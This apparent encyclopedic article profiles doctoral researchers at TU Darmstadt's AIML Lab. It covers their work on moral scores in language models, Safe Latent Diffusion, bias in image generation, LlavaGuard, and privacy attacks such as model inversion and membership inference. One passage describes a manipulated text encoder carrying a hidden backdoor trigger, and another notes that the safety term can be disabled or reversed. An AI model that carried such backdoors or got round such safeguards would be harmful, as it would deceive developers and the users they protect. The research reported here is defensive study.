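# Doctoral researchers of TU Darmstadt's AIML Lab, their dissertations and their later posts

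## The lab, its partner institutes and the German doctorate

The Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab (AIML Lab) is a research group in the computer science department of the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), south of Frankfurt. The German computer scientist Kristian Kersting heads it. Several of its doctoral researchers worked on problems that now fall under AI safety. Patrick Schramowski, Manuel Brack and Felix Friedrich studied safer image generation and moral values in language models. Lukas Struppek and Dominik Hintersdorf studied privacy and security. Wolfgang Stammer, Quentin Delfosse and Björn Deiseroth studied explanation and reasoning. Devendra Singh Dhami, a postdoc, also worked on reasoning.

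TU Darmstadt awards the lab's doctorates but does not always pay the doctoral researchers. A state-wide AI centre, a national research institute and a private company have also taken part in the lab's work, and they are listed alongside the university on papers and staff pages.

### Kersting and his lab

Kersting received his doctorate from the University of Freiburg in 2006 and won the European prize for the best AI dissertation of that year. He then spent a year at MIT, led a group at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, and was a professor in Bonn (in the faculty of agriculture) and Dortmund. The lab's history in Darmstadt begins in 2017, when he moved there as professor of machine learning. He has been full professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning since 2019.

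The lab also works on subjects it took up before safety. Kersting made his name in statistical relational AI, which uses logic to describe individuals and the relations between them, and probability to handle uncertainty. A model of this kind can include a rule that a person's chance of having the flu depends on who else in the household has it, and apply that rule to every household in a database. Much of the technical work goes into computing the answers quickly, for example by treating interchangeable individuals as a group.

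The website of TU Darmstadt's *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Lab* lists generative modelling and trustworthy machine learning alongside this older line of research, and mentions collaboration with cognitive science and robotics. The lab's recent prizes give some idea of this range. It won a runner-up award in 2025 for a paper on choosing a learning algorithm's settings, and a workshop's best paper award in 2026 for one on large models of time series.

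The lab also helps build language models. *AI for Europe* (TU Darmstadt, 2026) describes the university's part in Soofi, a project to which the German economics ministry gave 20 million euros. The consortium's first model, Soofi S, has 30 billion parameters and was trained mainly on English and German text. Four members of Kersting's team (Ruben Härle, Lukas Helff, Maurice Kraus and Sebastian Sztwiertnia) work on Soofi. They are setting up a data pipeline in which language models check the quality of European training text, training a model for logical reasoning, and looking for designs that use less energy than the transformer, the standard architecture of language models.

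### University posts, hessian.AI and DFKI

Doctoral researchers in the lab usually earn their doctorates while employed as researchers at the university. In an advertisement for such a job in a related research group, TU Darmstadt offers the "opportunity for further qualification (doctoral dissertation)" and says that carrying out the duties also serves that purpose. The employee's paid research and dissertation research are therefore largely the same.

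Larger projects often pay for posts like this, and Kersting has helped to lead several. WhiteBox (2020 to 2025) combined AI and cognitive science to make "black box" models, whose inner workings are hard to follow, easier to understand. 3AI (2021 to 2025) had money from Hesse's science ministry. According to *3AI the third wave of AI*, it set out to combine machine learning, optimization and reasoning, on the view that none of them alone is enough for a complex AI system. The current project, Reasonable Artificial Intelligence (RAI), runs from 2026 to 2032 as a cluster of excellence, funded by a large grant that German universities compete for nationally. Its *Call for Applications* offered fully funded doctoral posts from early 2026 in each of the cluster's four research labs.

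The cluster works closely with hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence. On 31 August 2020 (TU Darmstadt, *AI Centre Hesse established on 31 August 2020*), thirteen universities in the state founded the centre, which has its main site at TU Darmstadt and a second in Frankfurt. TU Darmstadt's *Founding of the Hesse Centre for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the state promised 38 million euros for a five-year development phase and 20 additional professorships. TU Darmstadt's *12 Million Euros for AI Center hessian.AI* reports a later grant. Kersting and his Darmstadt colleague Mira Mezini have directed the centre together since its founding. Because hessian.AI is a joint institution of universities, doctoral researchers who list it as an affiliation still receive their degrees from one of its members.

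DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is a separate research institute with sites in several German cities. It cannot award doctorates, so its doctoral researchers submit their dissertations to a university. In June 2022 it opened a laboratory in Darmstadt with three research areas, one of them led by Kersting. Antonio Krüger, who chairs DFKI's executive board, told the press service idw that the aim was to strengthen basic research in machine learning.

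Kersting's area became the research department Foundations of Systems AI, or SAINT, which studies how to combine different AI methods into one system with a sound mathematical basis. DFKI's *Foundations of Systems AI* compares the approach to systems biology. In Kersting's example, recognising a road sign takes perception, while working out what to do about it takes reasoning. Researchers usually treat the two with different sets of methods, and SAINT studies how to combine them. Kersting heads both a university lab and an institute department in the same city, so a researcher can move from one to the other and keep the same boss and much the same topic.

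### Lab1141 and Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, joined the arrangement in 2024. It built language models for businesses and public authorities, and commentators once called it Germany's answer to OpenAI. That August, its research arm and TU Darmstadt announced Lab1141, a joint laboratory for safe and transparent generative AI. Hütig (2024) explains in *Lab 1141 for safe and transparent GenAI* that the digits are the alphabet positions of the letters in AA, for Aleph Alpha, and DA, for Darmstadt.

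Aleph Alpha pays for the doctoral posts. Aleph Alpha (2024) promised new positions at the university, funded through its research fellowships, and industrial doctoral roles in the company's team. The clearest account of the terms is in an advertisement for one fellowship, Aleph Alpha's *PhD Fellowship (LLM Architecture Optimization) (f/m/d)*. The fellow aims to complete a doctorate in three years, spending on average half the time at the company in Heidelberg and half at the university in Darmstadt. Kersting supervises the group, and each fellow also has an industry supervisor. Applicants may propose their "dream research topic" if it fits the work of the company's foundation models team. Aleph Alpha also advertised a post on the safety of language models, *PhD Fellowship (LLM Safety) (f/m/d)*, which had closed to applications by November 2025.

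It is harder to tell how much of the laboratory's work has been about safety in practice. Its own page, Aleph Alpha's *Advancing Safe and Transparent Generative AI*, lists three research areas: safety, alignment and security; robustness and the detection of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact); and explainable AI. The highlights on the same page are the company's Pharia language models, a method for training networks of different sizes, and a language model design that does not use a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. These may well be useful, but they are mostly contributions to building models and are not closely related to the stated areas.

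Kersting supervises the fellows and also has a financial interest in the company that funds them. On his university page he writes, "I am an investor of Aleph Alpha", and lists the investment among his efforts to create value in the economy and society. He does not say there how large his stake is. His investment is not evidence that any result is wrong, but it is relevant to anyone weighing research from the laboratory that reflects well on Aleph Alpha's products.

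Aleph Alpha has struggled since the laboratory opened. Its accumulated losses about doubled during 2025, from 31.7 million euros to 65.8 million, according to its group balance sheet, the *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The founder, Jonas Andrulis, stepped down as chief executive. After a strategy review that began in the second half of 2025, the company announced that it would cut about 50 jobs.

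In April 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha in a deal that valued the combined company at roughly 20 billion dollars. Cohere is much the larger partner in what the two firms present as a merger. Mukherjee and Ersen, citing the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, put the share for Aleph Alpha's owners at about 10%. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, the German firm had already stopped competing to build large language models. That judgement may have been premature, since dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported in October that the company had released a new language model, Kolibri, for public administration and industry.

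The takeover was still pending in the autumn. On 31 July 2026 the German parliament's lobby register still listed Aleph Alpha as a separate company with two chief executives (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). On 16 September Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement, which Cohere said was subject to final regulatory approvals. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the firms expected to complete the deal before the end of the year, and that Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach would become Cohere's chief research officer. In late October Cohere (2026) announced a funding round with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars. As of early December there appears to be no public report that the takeover is complete.

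The future of Lab1141 is uncertain. The latest public mention of it seems to be in a March 2026 version of Aleph Alpha's research page, *Pioneering Sovereign, Human-Centric AI*, which describes the laboratory as a team of doctoral researchers and postdocs working on explainable AI. Neither partner seems to have announced its closure. Cohere plans to keep the Heidelberg office as a research centre, so the fellows' second workplace should survive the takeover. Riehl does not report whether Cohere will keep paying for fellowships in Darmstadt.

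### The German doctorate

A doctoral researcher in German computer science is usually a salaried employee on a fixed-term contract who often does some teaching. There is little coursework. After some years of research, the candidate submits a dissertation, which in this field often combines papers the candidate has already published with colleagues. Two professors, the referees (*Gutachter*), assess it in writing, and one of them is normally the supervisor. If their reports are favourable, the candidate defends the work in an oral examination before a committee. Finally, the candidate must publish the dissertation. At TU Darmstadt, candidates commonly do this through TUprints, the university's open online repository, where the entry for a dissertation usually lists the referees and the date of the oral examination.

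Records can give two different years for the same dissertation, because a candidate who passes the examination in the autumn may not publish the dissertation until the following spring. Often, the main results have been public for years by the time the dissertation appears, and several co-authors contributed to them.

Lists of the lab's people mix doctoral researchers with postdocs. A postdoc already has a doctorate, sometimes from another university, and does a few years of further research in the lab. Dhami, for example, took his doctorate in the United States before he came to Darmstadt. Others stayed on as postdocs after a Darmstadt doctorate, so they appear first in one role and then in the other. A name on a list, or on a paper with Kersting, therefore does not prove that someone wrote a dissertation in the lab.

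The lists are also unreliable for current jobs. Some of the lab's pages still place researchers in Darmstadt when their employers list them elsewhere. The employer's page or the researcher's own is better evidence, but the month it dates from matters because people in this field change jobs often. The following sections use such pages for current posts.

### Embeddings, diffusion models and CLIP

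Three technical ideas come up in much of the lab's safety research.

An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a sentence, an image or some other input. Training tends to give similar lists to inputs with similar meanings. The embedding of "the dog is asleep" will usually be closer to that of "a puppy is napping" than to that of "the bank raised its rates".

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It is trained on real images with noise added, and learns to estimate that noise. If the prompt is a red bicycle against a wall, the rough areas of colour form first, and the spokes and bricks become clear only in later steps.

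CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, represents images and texts as embeddings in one shared space, so a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence. For example, the embedding of a cat photograph is closer to that of the words "a photo of a cat" than to that of "a photo of a truck". Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator released in 2022, used CLIP's text encoder to turn a user's request into numbers that guide the removal of noise.

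## Schramowski, Brack and Friedrich on moral values and image generation

Patrick Schramowski joined the lab in 2017 and passed his doctoral examination on 20 March 2023. His referees were Kersting and Alexander Fraser, then at LMU Munich. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Machine Ethics*, Schramowski (2023) started from the familiar worry that large models learn stereotypes and abuse from unfiltered web data. He argued that they also learn much about what people approve and disapprove of, and that developers can use this knowledge to restrain the same models, though he admitted that the idea is "arguably" circular.

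### The Moral Choice Machine

The first method in the dissertation uses sentence embeddings. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, took a question such as "Should I kill people?" and two opposite answers, one meaning yes and one meaning no. They turned all three into embeddings with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model, and measured which answer lay closer to the question:

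bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Here q, a and b are the embeddings of the question, the yes answer and the no answer. The cosine, cos, measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. A positive result means the question is closer to the yes answer. Because a question's wording affects the result, the researchers put each action into ten templates, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?", and averaged the ten differences.

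"Kill time" scored 0.009 and "kill people" −0.047. When the researchers scored 50 verbs with pleasant associations and 50 with unpleasant ones, the two groups separated at about −0.02 rather than zero. The scores correlated at 0.73 with an older measure based on single words. This is a fairly weak test because it compares one set of embeddings with another and involves no human judgements of the actions. Schramowski acknowledges in the dissertation that he had checked whole phrases only by inspection.

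Adding positive adjectives can easily distort the method's scores. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.0191, higher than "kill time". The encoder's output seems to depend on how pleasant the words are as well as on the action. The scores are also unreliable for comparing unrelated actions. "Eat animal products" scored lower than "kill people", and "torture prisoners" had a slightly positive score.

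Schramowski and colleagues also retrained the encoder on texts from different periods and traditions to trace how moral attitudes change. Some of the results look plausible. "Go to church" ranked eleventh of well over a hundred actions in a collection of religious books and national constitutions, and much lower in most of the others. But "travel to Germany" came second in the same collection, which doesn't contain the phrase. Its score must come from the encoder's earlier training or from unrelated sentences, so it is hard to treat these rankings as a record of what the writers believed.

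Sophie Jentzsch wrote her master's thesis with the lab in 2018 and was first author of the 2019 conference paper that introduced the Moral Choice Machine. For the longer 2020 article, she helped design the study, run the experiments and write the first draft. She did not stay for a doctorate in the lab. In December 2025, her page *About Sophie* described her as a doctoral student at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), where she has worked since 2019. She studies bias in language models and computational humour.

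### A moral direction in BERT

The second method looks for a single direction in a model's embedding space that runs from disapproved to approved actions, instead of using yes and no answers. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues applied it to a version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, that had been adapted to produce sentence embeddings. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2022.

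The researchers chose 54 verbs, some positive, some negative and some neutral, and embedded them in questions like those of the Moral Choice Machine. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. They called this the moral direction, m. The score of any new phrase with embedding u is its position along that direction:

score(u, m) = u · m

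They divided the scores by the largest absolute value, which belonged to "kill people", so the results range from −1 to 1. The direction accounted for about 26% of the variation among the embeddings, which the researchers concede is fairly low.

To check the scores against people's views, they put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 volunteers in Darmstadt, and then to 234 people recruited online in ten countries. They converted the answers to the same scale, so that 1 means everyone said yes. BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the first group's answers and 0.79 with the second's. Some individual results, with the Darmstadt group in the third column:

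| Action | BERT | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT's moral scores agree with the participants' answers, even where the judgement depends on context, as with killing time and killing people. The agreement is much weaker in the middle of the scale. The online group was also unevenly spread across the world, with 53 people from Brazil, 45 from India and five from all of Africa.

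When the researchers repeated the analysis with randomly chosen verbs, the main direction correlated at best moderately with the human answers, and for some sets not at all. So BERT's embeddings do contain information about approval, but it became the dominant pattern only after someone supplied verbs that already differed in that respect.

A harder test used pairs of sentences that differ by a few words, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. With no training on the task, the moral direction identified the more acceptable sentence in 84% of 966 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

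Schramowski and colleagues then used the score to filter the output of another language model, GPT-2. At each step GPT-2 generates several likely next words. The filter scores the text with each word added and removes words that bring the score below a threshold, but always keeps at least five. The researchers tried this on 100,000 openings from a public test of toxic language. GPT-2 alone produced at least one extremely toxic continuation for 9.82% of the openings. The filter cut this to 1.17%, compared with about 2.6% for two competing methods. A stricter threshold made the text oddly sweet, with GPT-2 continuing the opening "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" with "angel in my life".

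### Whether the scores measure morality

A high score shows that a phrase resembles other phrases people approve of in writing, not that the action is right. Schramowski and colleagues define morality descriptively, as the norms a group holds, and warn that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and should not be used for advice. They also note that BERT was trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia, so it may reflect English-speaking cultures of this century.

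Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, do not think such a definition settles the matter. They surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and listed the 2022 article among eleven works that are presented as applied or descriptive ethics but end up making moral judgements. They argue that this shift happens when a model scores a situation nobody has rated. The researchers started with data on what people think, but the model then produces a verdict that no moral argument supports.

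*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a similar case against Delphi, a model from another group that answered users' moral questions. If people disagree, a description of their views should record the disagreement, but giving a verdict means choosing one side. In the Darmstadt data, for example, the online participants were evenly split on owning a gun for self-defence and the Darmstadt volunteers were mostly opposed, while BERT gives a single number, −0.7.

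The descriptive definition seems a reasonable defence as long as the score is only a measurement. It is less convincing for the filter, which uses the score to delete words. A filter that rates eating meat at −0.6 could steer a model away from a subject that most of the online participants had no objection to. This may be acceptable if it reduces abuse, but somebody has to make that judgement, and it can't be derived from the embeddings. In the dissertation, Schramowski advises using such methods only with a person in control.

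### From text to pictures

Later chapters of the dissertation apply the same idea to images. Schramowski used photographs that people had rated for their moral content to turn CLIP into a detector of inappropriate images. He called it Q16, after the question in a standard dataset questionnaire that asks whether the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. He ran it on large public image collections, including LAION-5B, which has more than five billion image-text pairs from the web. The makers of Stable Diffusion drew their training data from LAION-5B. The dissertation also covers learning from corrected explanations, which he worked on with Wolfgang Stammer.

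Schramowski has been a researcher in DFKI's SAINT department since 2022, the year before he finished his doctorate. On his undated lab page, he calls himself a research group leader at DFKI. In December 2024, DFKI's staff page listed him in SAINT but gave no job title.

### Guidance and Safe Latent Diffusion

Manuel Brack worked directly on controlling image generators. He passed his examination on 7 April 2025, with Kersting and Björn Ommer as referees. Ommer's group developed latent diffusion, the method on which Stable Diffusion is based. In *Instructing Generative Image Models*, Brack (2025) argued that a text prompt alone gives users too little control over the picture, and developed several ways to add more, most of which change the guidance.

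At each step a diffusion model estimates the noise in the current image, z. In ordinary guidance it makes two estimates, one without the prompt, ε(z), and one with the prompt p, ε(z, p). The difference between them indicates how the prompt changes the picture. The program exaggerates that difference by a factor g:

ε̂ = ε(z) + g · [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

When g is 1, the result is the estimate for the prompt. Stable Diffusion commonly uses about 7.5, which makes the picture follow the text more closely.

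Schramowski, Brack, Björn Deiseroth and Kersting published Safe Latent Diffusion at a computer vision conference in 2023. It adds a third estimate, ε(z, s), where s is a text that describes unwanted content with words such as "hate", "violence" and "nudity". The program subtracts the direction of this text from the direction of the prompt:

ε̂ = ε(z) + g · [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − μ · (ε(z, s) − ε(z))]

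The weight μ varies across the estimate. It is zero where the prompt already leads well away from the unwanted content, so a harmless picture should change little. The program can also wait a few steps before applying the correction, which preserves the picture's overall layout. The method applies Schramowski's circular idea to pictures by relying on what the model has already learned about violence or nudity, so it needs no retraining.

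The researchers built a test set called Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P, from 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. The prompts cover seven kinds of content, including self-harm, sexual content and illegal activity, and many of them contain no obviously offensive word. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and checked them with Q16 and a nudity detector. The share of images that counted as inappropriate fell from 39% without the safety term to 9% at its strongest setting.

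This is a large reduction, though roughly one image in eleven still failed on prompts chosen to cause trouble. The rates also depend on two automatic detectors, one of which came from the same researchers, and any detector errors affect the results. A more basic limit is that Stable Diffusion is open software, so anyone who runs it can switch the safety term off, or reverse its sign to steer towards the unwanted content. Safe Latent Diffusion is therefore useful to a company that runs an image service and wants to protect its users, but it offers very little protection against someone who sets out to make harmful pictures on their own computer.

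### SEGA and LEdits++

Brack extended the technique from safety to general editing. SEGA, presented in 2023, lets a user add or remove any concept they can describe in words, such as glasses on a portrait. It computes a direction for the concept and keeps only its largest values, which tend to belong to the relevant part of the picture, so the rest stays much the same. A user can apply several edits at once.

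SEGA works on pictures the model is generating. LEdits++, from 2024, does something similar for existing photographs. It finds noise from which the diffusion model would reproduce the photograph, then generates the picture again from that noise with the requested changes, using a mask to confine them to the right area. Brack was joint first author with Felix Friedrich and Katharina Kornmeier. The dissertation also includes MultiFusion, an image generator that accepts prompts in several languages and prompts that mix text with pictures.

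As of November 2026, Brack's own page, *Manuel Brack*, lists him as an applied research scientist at Adobe Firefly, Adobe's family of image generators, in San Jose, California. He interned at Adobe in 2023 and 2024 while employed as a researcher at DFKI. He keeps an adjunct position at hessian.AI and in 2024 co-founded Occiglot, a research collective that develops open language models in Europe.

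### Friedrich on stereotypes

Felix Friedrich worked on bias in image generation, which a list of banned subjects cannot fix. A single portrait of a male banker is harmless, and the bias shows only when nearly every banker the model draws is a white man in a suit. Friedrich gives this example in hessian.AI's *Pragmatic AI for less bias and more fairness*, along with nurses who are always women.

In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2025) report that image generators reproduce biases in their training data and may reinforce them. Their remedy, Fair Diffusion, uses the same kind of guidance as SEGA. The user sets target proportions, for example as many women as men among firefighters. When a prompt mentions a firefighter, the program picks a woman or a man at random in those proportions, then steers the image towards that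 choice and away from the other. Over many pictures, the mix approaches the target. The model needs no retraining, and the user can change the target at any time.

Fair Diffusion lets the user choose the target. Equal numbers of women and men, the actual share of women in a profession and their share in some future workforce are all defensible targets, and they produce different images. "It is incredibly difficult to remove or reduce biases without introducing new biases," Friedrich told hessian.AI. He made a similar point about moral values in language models, suggesting that a model from 20 years ago would probably have approved of a flight to New York and that a current one would be more critical. He has also proposed giving a model a separate collection of corrections to consult, which would change its answers without retraining it, though he asks who gets to write the corrections.

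Rewording the prompt would be a simpler remedy, but a later study suggests that it works poorly. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2025) asked image generators for portraits of people with particular occupations or character traits, using equivalent prompts in several languages, and compared how often the pictures showed men and women. The generators had strong gender biases, and the size of the bias changed with the language. Part of the difficulty is that German and many other languages have separate masculine and feminine words for most occupations. Neutral descriptions, such as "a person who treats patients" instead of "a doctor", helped only a little, and the pictures matched the request less well. Fraser, Schramowski's second referee, was a co-author.

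### LlavaGuard

LlavaGuard checks existing pictures, whether they come from a generator or a training set, whereas the methods described so far change how a model generates pictures. Friedrich, Brack and Lukas Helff, another member of the lab, share first authorship of the paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

LlavaGuard is a set of models that take an image and a written safety policy and return a rating of safe or unsafe, the category concerned and a short reason. The standard policy has nine categories, including weapons, self-harm and cruelty to animals. The researchers trained the models on images that people had labelled in the same format. They also trained on altered policies, so that the same image could be safe under one and unsafe under another. An archive of war photography can therefore allow pictures that a children's website would block. Q16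 can't be adjusted in this way because its definition of inappropriate content is fixed in advance.

The models have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the smallest can run on modest hardware. In the researchers' tests, they were more accurate than existing safeguards and general-purpose models, and better at following a policy after it changed. The written reasons should make mistakes easier to spot, though a plausible reason does not prove that the model reached its rating that way.

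Helff was still in Kersting's team in 2026, working on Soofi. Friedrich's own page dates his doctoral work with Kersting from 2021 to 2025 but doesn't give his dissertation title or examination date. He also co-led Lab1141 in 2024 and 2025. He has left Darmstadt, and as of May 2026 he was a postdoc in Montreal at Meta FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, working on image and video generators. One of his 2026 papers is about making generated videos obey the laws of physics.

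## Struppek and Hintersdorf on privacy and security

Lukas Struppek and Dominik Hintersdorf studied what trained models reveal about their training data and how easily outsiders can manipulate those models. Both began their doctorates in 2021, Struppek after a degree in industrial engineering and management in Karlsruhe and Hintersdorf after one in computer science in Darmstadt. They defended their dissertations on 9 April and 2 July 2025.

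Struppek and Hintersdorf wrote most of their papers together, which makes it hard to divide the credit. For example, Hintersdorf is listed first on *Finding NeMo*, but the paper marks the two as equal contributors, and Struppek presented it in his doctoral defence. Both were also co-authors of SEGA and Fair Diffusion.

### KISTRA

Much of Struppek and Hintersdorf's early work was for KISTRA, a German research project on using AI for the early detection of crimes. The federal research ministry funded the project, which ran from July 2020 to December 2023. The police may need to train models on sensitive data, so the lab examined whether someone with access to a finished model could learn about that data. It did some of this work with ZITiS, the agency that develops technology for Germany's security authorities. The lab's final report, *Einsatz von KI zur Früherkennung von Straftaten* (Hintersdorf,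 Struppek and Kersting, 2024), lists 13 publications from the project, all co-written by both men.

The lab studied two kinds of attack. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, confirming that someone's record was included reveals that they were a patient there. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the model has learned about a class, such as the face of a person it can recognise.

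The lab found membership inference less reliable than earlier research had suggested. In its tests, three common methods that rely on a model's confidence wrongly identified between 39% and 60% of unseen images as training data. Neural networks are often very confident about images they have never seen, so high confidence is poor evidence that an image was in the training data. When the researchers corrected this overconfidence, the methods produced fewer false positives and became more of a threat to privacy.

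The lab planned no commercial use of the results and said it would share them with ZITiS, the Federal Criminal Police Office and other authorities. It did not build its tests into the wider project's software because the partners' models would each have needed extensive changes. The lab therefore contributed mainly knowledge about risks, along with public code for demonstrating them.

### Struppek on manipulated images, encoders and letters

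Struppek's dissertation, *Understanding and Mitigating Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in June 2025. It won the IANUS Award that September, which Struppek describes as a prize for research that promotes peace and responsibility for security in the natural and technical sciences.

One study he presented in his defence concerns NeuralHash, part of a system Apple proposed in 2021 to find known images of child abuse on users' devices. NeuralHash turns each picture into a short digital fingerprint, which the system compares with a list of fingerprints of the known images. The researchers found that small changes to a picture could prevent a match, and that someone could alter a harmless picture so that it matched. The second weakness is perhaps more worrying for ordinary users, since it could cast suspicion on an innocent person.

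Another study examined text encoders, which turn prompts into embeddings for image generators and which developers often download from someone else. Struppek reports in *Publications* that a manipulated encoder can handle ordinary prompts normally but change the picture when a secret trigger appears. A developer who tests a few prompts is therefore unlikely to notice the manipulation.

The third study examined letters from other scripts that look like Latin ones but that computers treat as separate characters. A single such letter in a prompt can push the generated image towards stereotypes of the culture that uses the script. The researchers traced the effect to the text encoder and retrained it to treat the look-alikes as the corresponding Latin letters.

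### How label smoothing changes privacy

Label smoothing is a common training technique that usually makes an image classifier more accurate. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that it can also make a face recognition model reveal more about the people in its training data, and that reversing it makes the model reveal less.

A classifier normally learns from "hard" labels, which give the correct class a 1 and every other class a 0. Label smoothing mixes that label, y, with an equal share for each of the C classes:

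y′ = (1 − α) · y + α / C

With three classes and α = 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so the model learns to be less certain. With α = −0.3 it becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalises the model for giving any probability to the wrong classes.

The researchers trained models on two collections of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub (530 people) and CelebA (1,000 of its people), and then tried to reconstruct the faces. They used a separate classifier to check whether each reconstruction showed the right person. The table gives each model's accuracy on new photographs, followed by the share of reconstructions that the classifier identified as the right person.

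| Training | FaceScrub: accuracy | FaceScrub: accepted | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Positive smoothing (α = 0.1) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Negative smoothing (α = −0.05) | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

Positive smoothing improved the models, but it also improved the reconstructions, especially when there were few photographs of each person. Negative smoothing lowered accuracy by about three percentage points and made most reconstructions fail. On FaceScrub, 45.4% of reconstructions still succeeded against the better of two existing defences, which also lowered accuracy more than negative smoothing did.

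The effect seems to come from how the model arranges its embeddings. Positive smoothing groups pictures of the same person tightly together and far from those of other people, which gives a reconstruction a clear target. Negative smoothing makes the groups overlap, so the search for a face keeps changing direction.

This leaves open whether negative smoothing removes information about faces or just makes it harder to find. Struppek and colleagues asked whether someone could adapt existing attacks to the defense. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) did so in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, raising the share of accepted reconstructions on FaceScrub from 10.5% to 69.2%. The share for an undefended model was 96.9%, so negative smoothing still gave some protection, but much less than the original numbers suggest.

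The score itself can also be wrong. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found that the classifiers used for scoring often accept faces that look nothing like the target. In one FaceScrub test, the classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions that did not resemble the right person. The absolute percentages in the table are therefore a doubtful measure of how many people an attacker could recognise.

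The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. Struppek and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the reconstructions alone and tested it on the real photographs. It identified 61.2% correctly when the reconstructions came from a model trained with hard labels, 71.0% with positive smoothing and 16.5% with negative smoothing. A developer of a face recognition system should probably avoid positive smoothing if the training photographs are private, but shouldn't rely on negative smoothing as the only safeguard.

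### Testing whether CLIP has seen a person

Hintersdorf's dissertation is called *Understanding and Mitigating Privacy Risks in Vision and Multi-Modal Models*; multi-modal models handle more than one kind of data, such as pictures and text. His best-known work on the subject includes a test for CLIP, the model that compares pictures with text. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, wanted to let people check whether a company had trained on their photographs. The test needs a name, some photographs and the ability to query the model, but no access to its inner workings or training data. It has five steps:

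1. The tester collects photographs of the person, up to 30 in the experiments.
2. The tester draws up a list of 1,000 possible names that includes the real one.
3. The tester puts each name into 21 sentence templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name.
4. For each photograph and template, CLIP picks the name whose sentence best matches the picture. The name it picks most often across the photographs is its answer for that template.
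5. If the answer is the real name for at least one template, the test concludes that the person was in the training data.

A model that was not trained on a person's photos together with their name should rarely pick that name from a thousand. A face's apparent sex or origin might still help it guess, so its chance of guessing correctly is not exactly one in a thousand. The researchers therefore needed to run the test on people who were not in the training data.

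Finding people who were absent from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, was difficult. All 507 celebrities the researchers first looked up were in it, as were ten of the 18 European actors they then chose because they seemed less likely to appear. The final experiment had 144 people who appeared fewer than 300 times each and only eight who did not appear at all. The test identified at least 69% of the first group and wrongly flagged nobody in the second. Eight people are too few to establish a low error rate, because a test that wrongly flags one person in five would still get all eight right about one time in six.

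In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, the researchers added named photographs of 100 celebrities to 2.8 million pictures whose captions contained no names, and left another 100 celebrities out. When the training data contained 75 photographs of each included celebrity, the test identified more than 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others. In the KISTRA report, Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the test produces no false positives, which is slightly too strong.

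The test is more likely to miss people who appear less often in the training data. It found about two in three people who had ten photographs there, and about one in four who had only one. It also depends on the model having learned the name and face together, so it may miss someone whose pictures appeared without a name. A positive result is fairly strong evidence that a person was in the data, but a negative result is only weak evidence that they weren't. This difference would matter in court, where the researchers suggest using the test.

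They later developed a way to make CLIP forget a person by retraining its text encoder to treat the person's name as "a person". The identity test then no longer detects that person. This protects privacy, but a company could also use the method to hide that it had trained a model on someone's photographs without permission.

### Finding NeMo

Image generators can also memorize training pictures closely enough to reproduce them. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 prompts known to produce copies.

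A diffusion model normally makes different pictures from different starting noise, but for a memorized prompt it moves towards the same picture every time. Their method, NeMo, therefore begins with a quick measure of copying, which compares the model's first denoising step across several samples of starting noise. If the steps are much more alike than for ordinary prompts, NeMo classifies the prompt as memorized.

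NeMo then searches the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. For each neuron it calculates how unusual the activity is:

z = (a − μ) / σ

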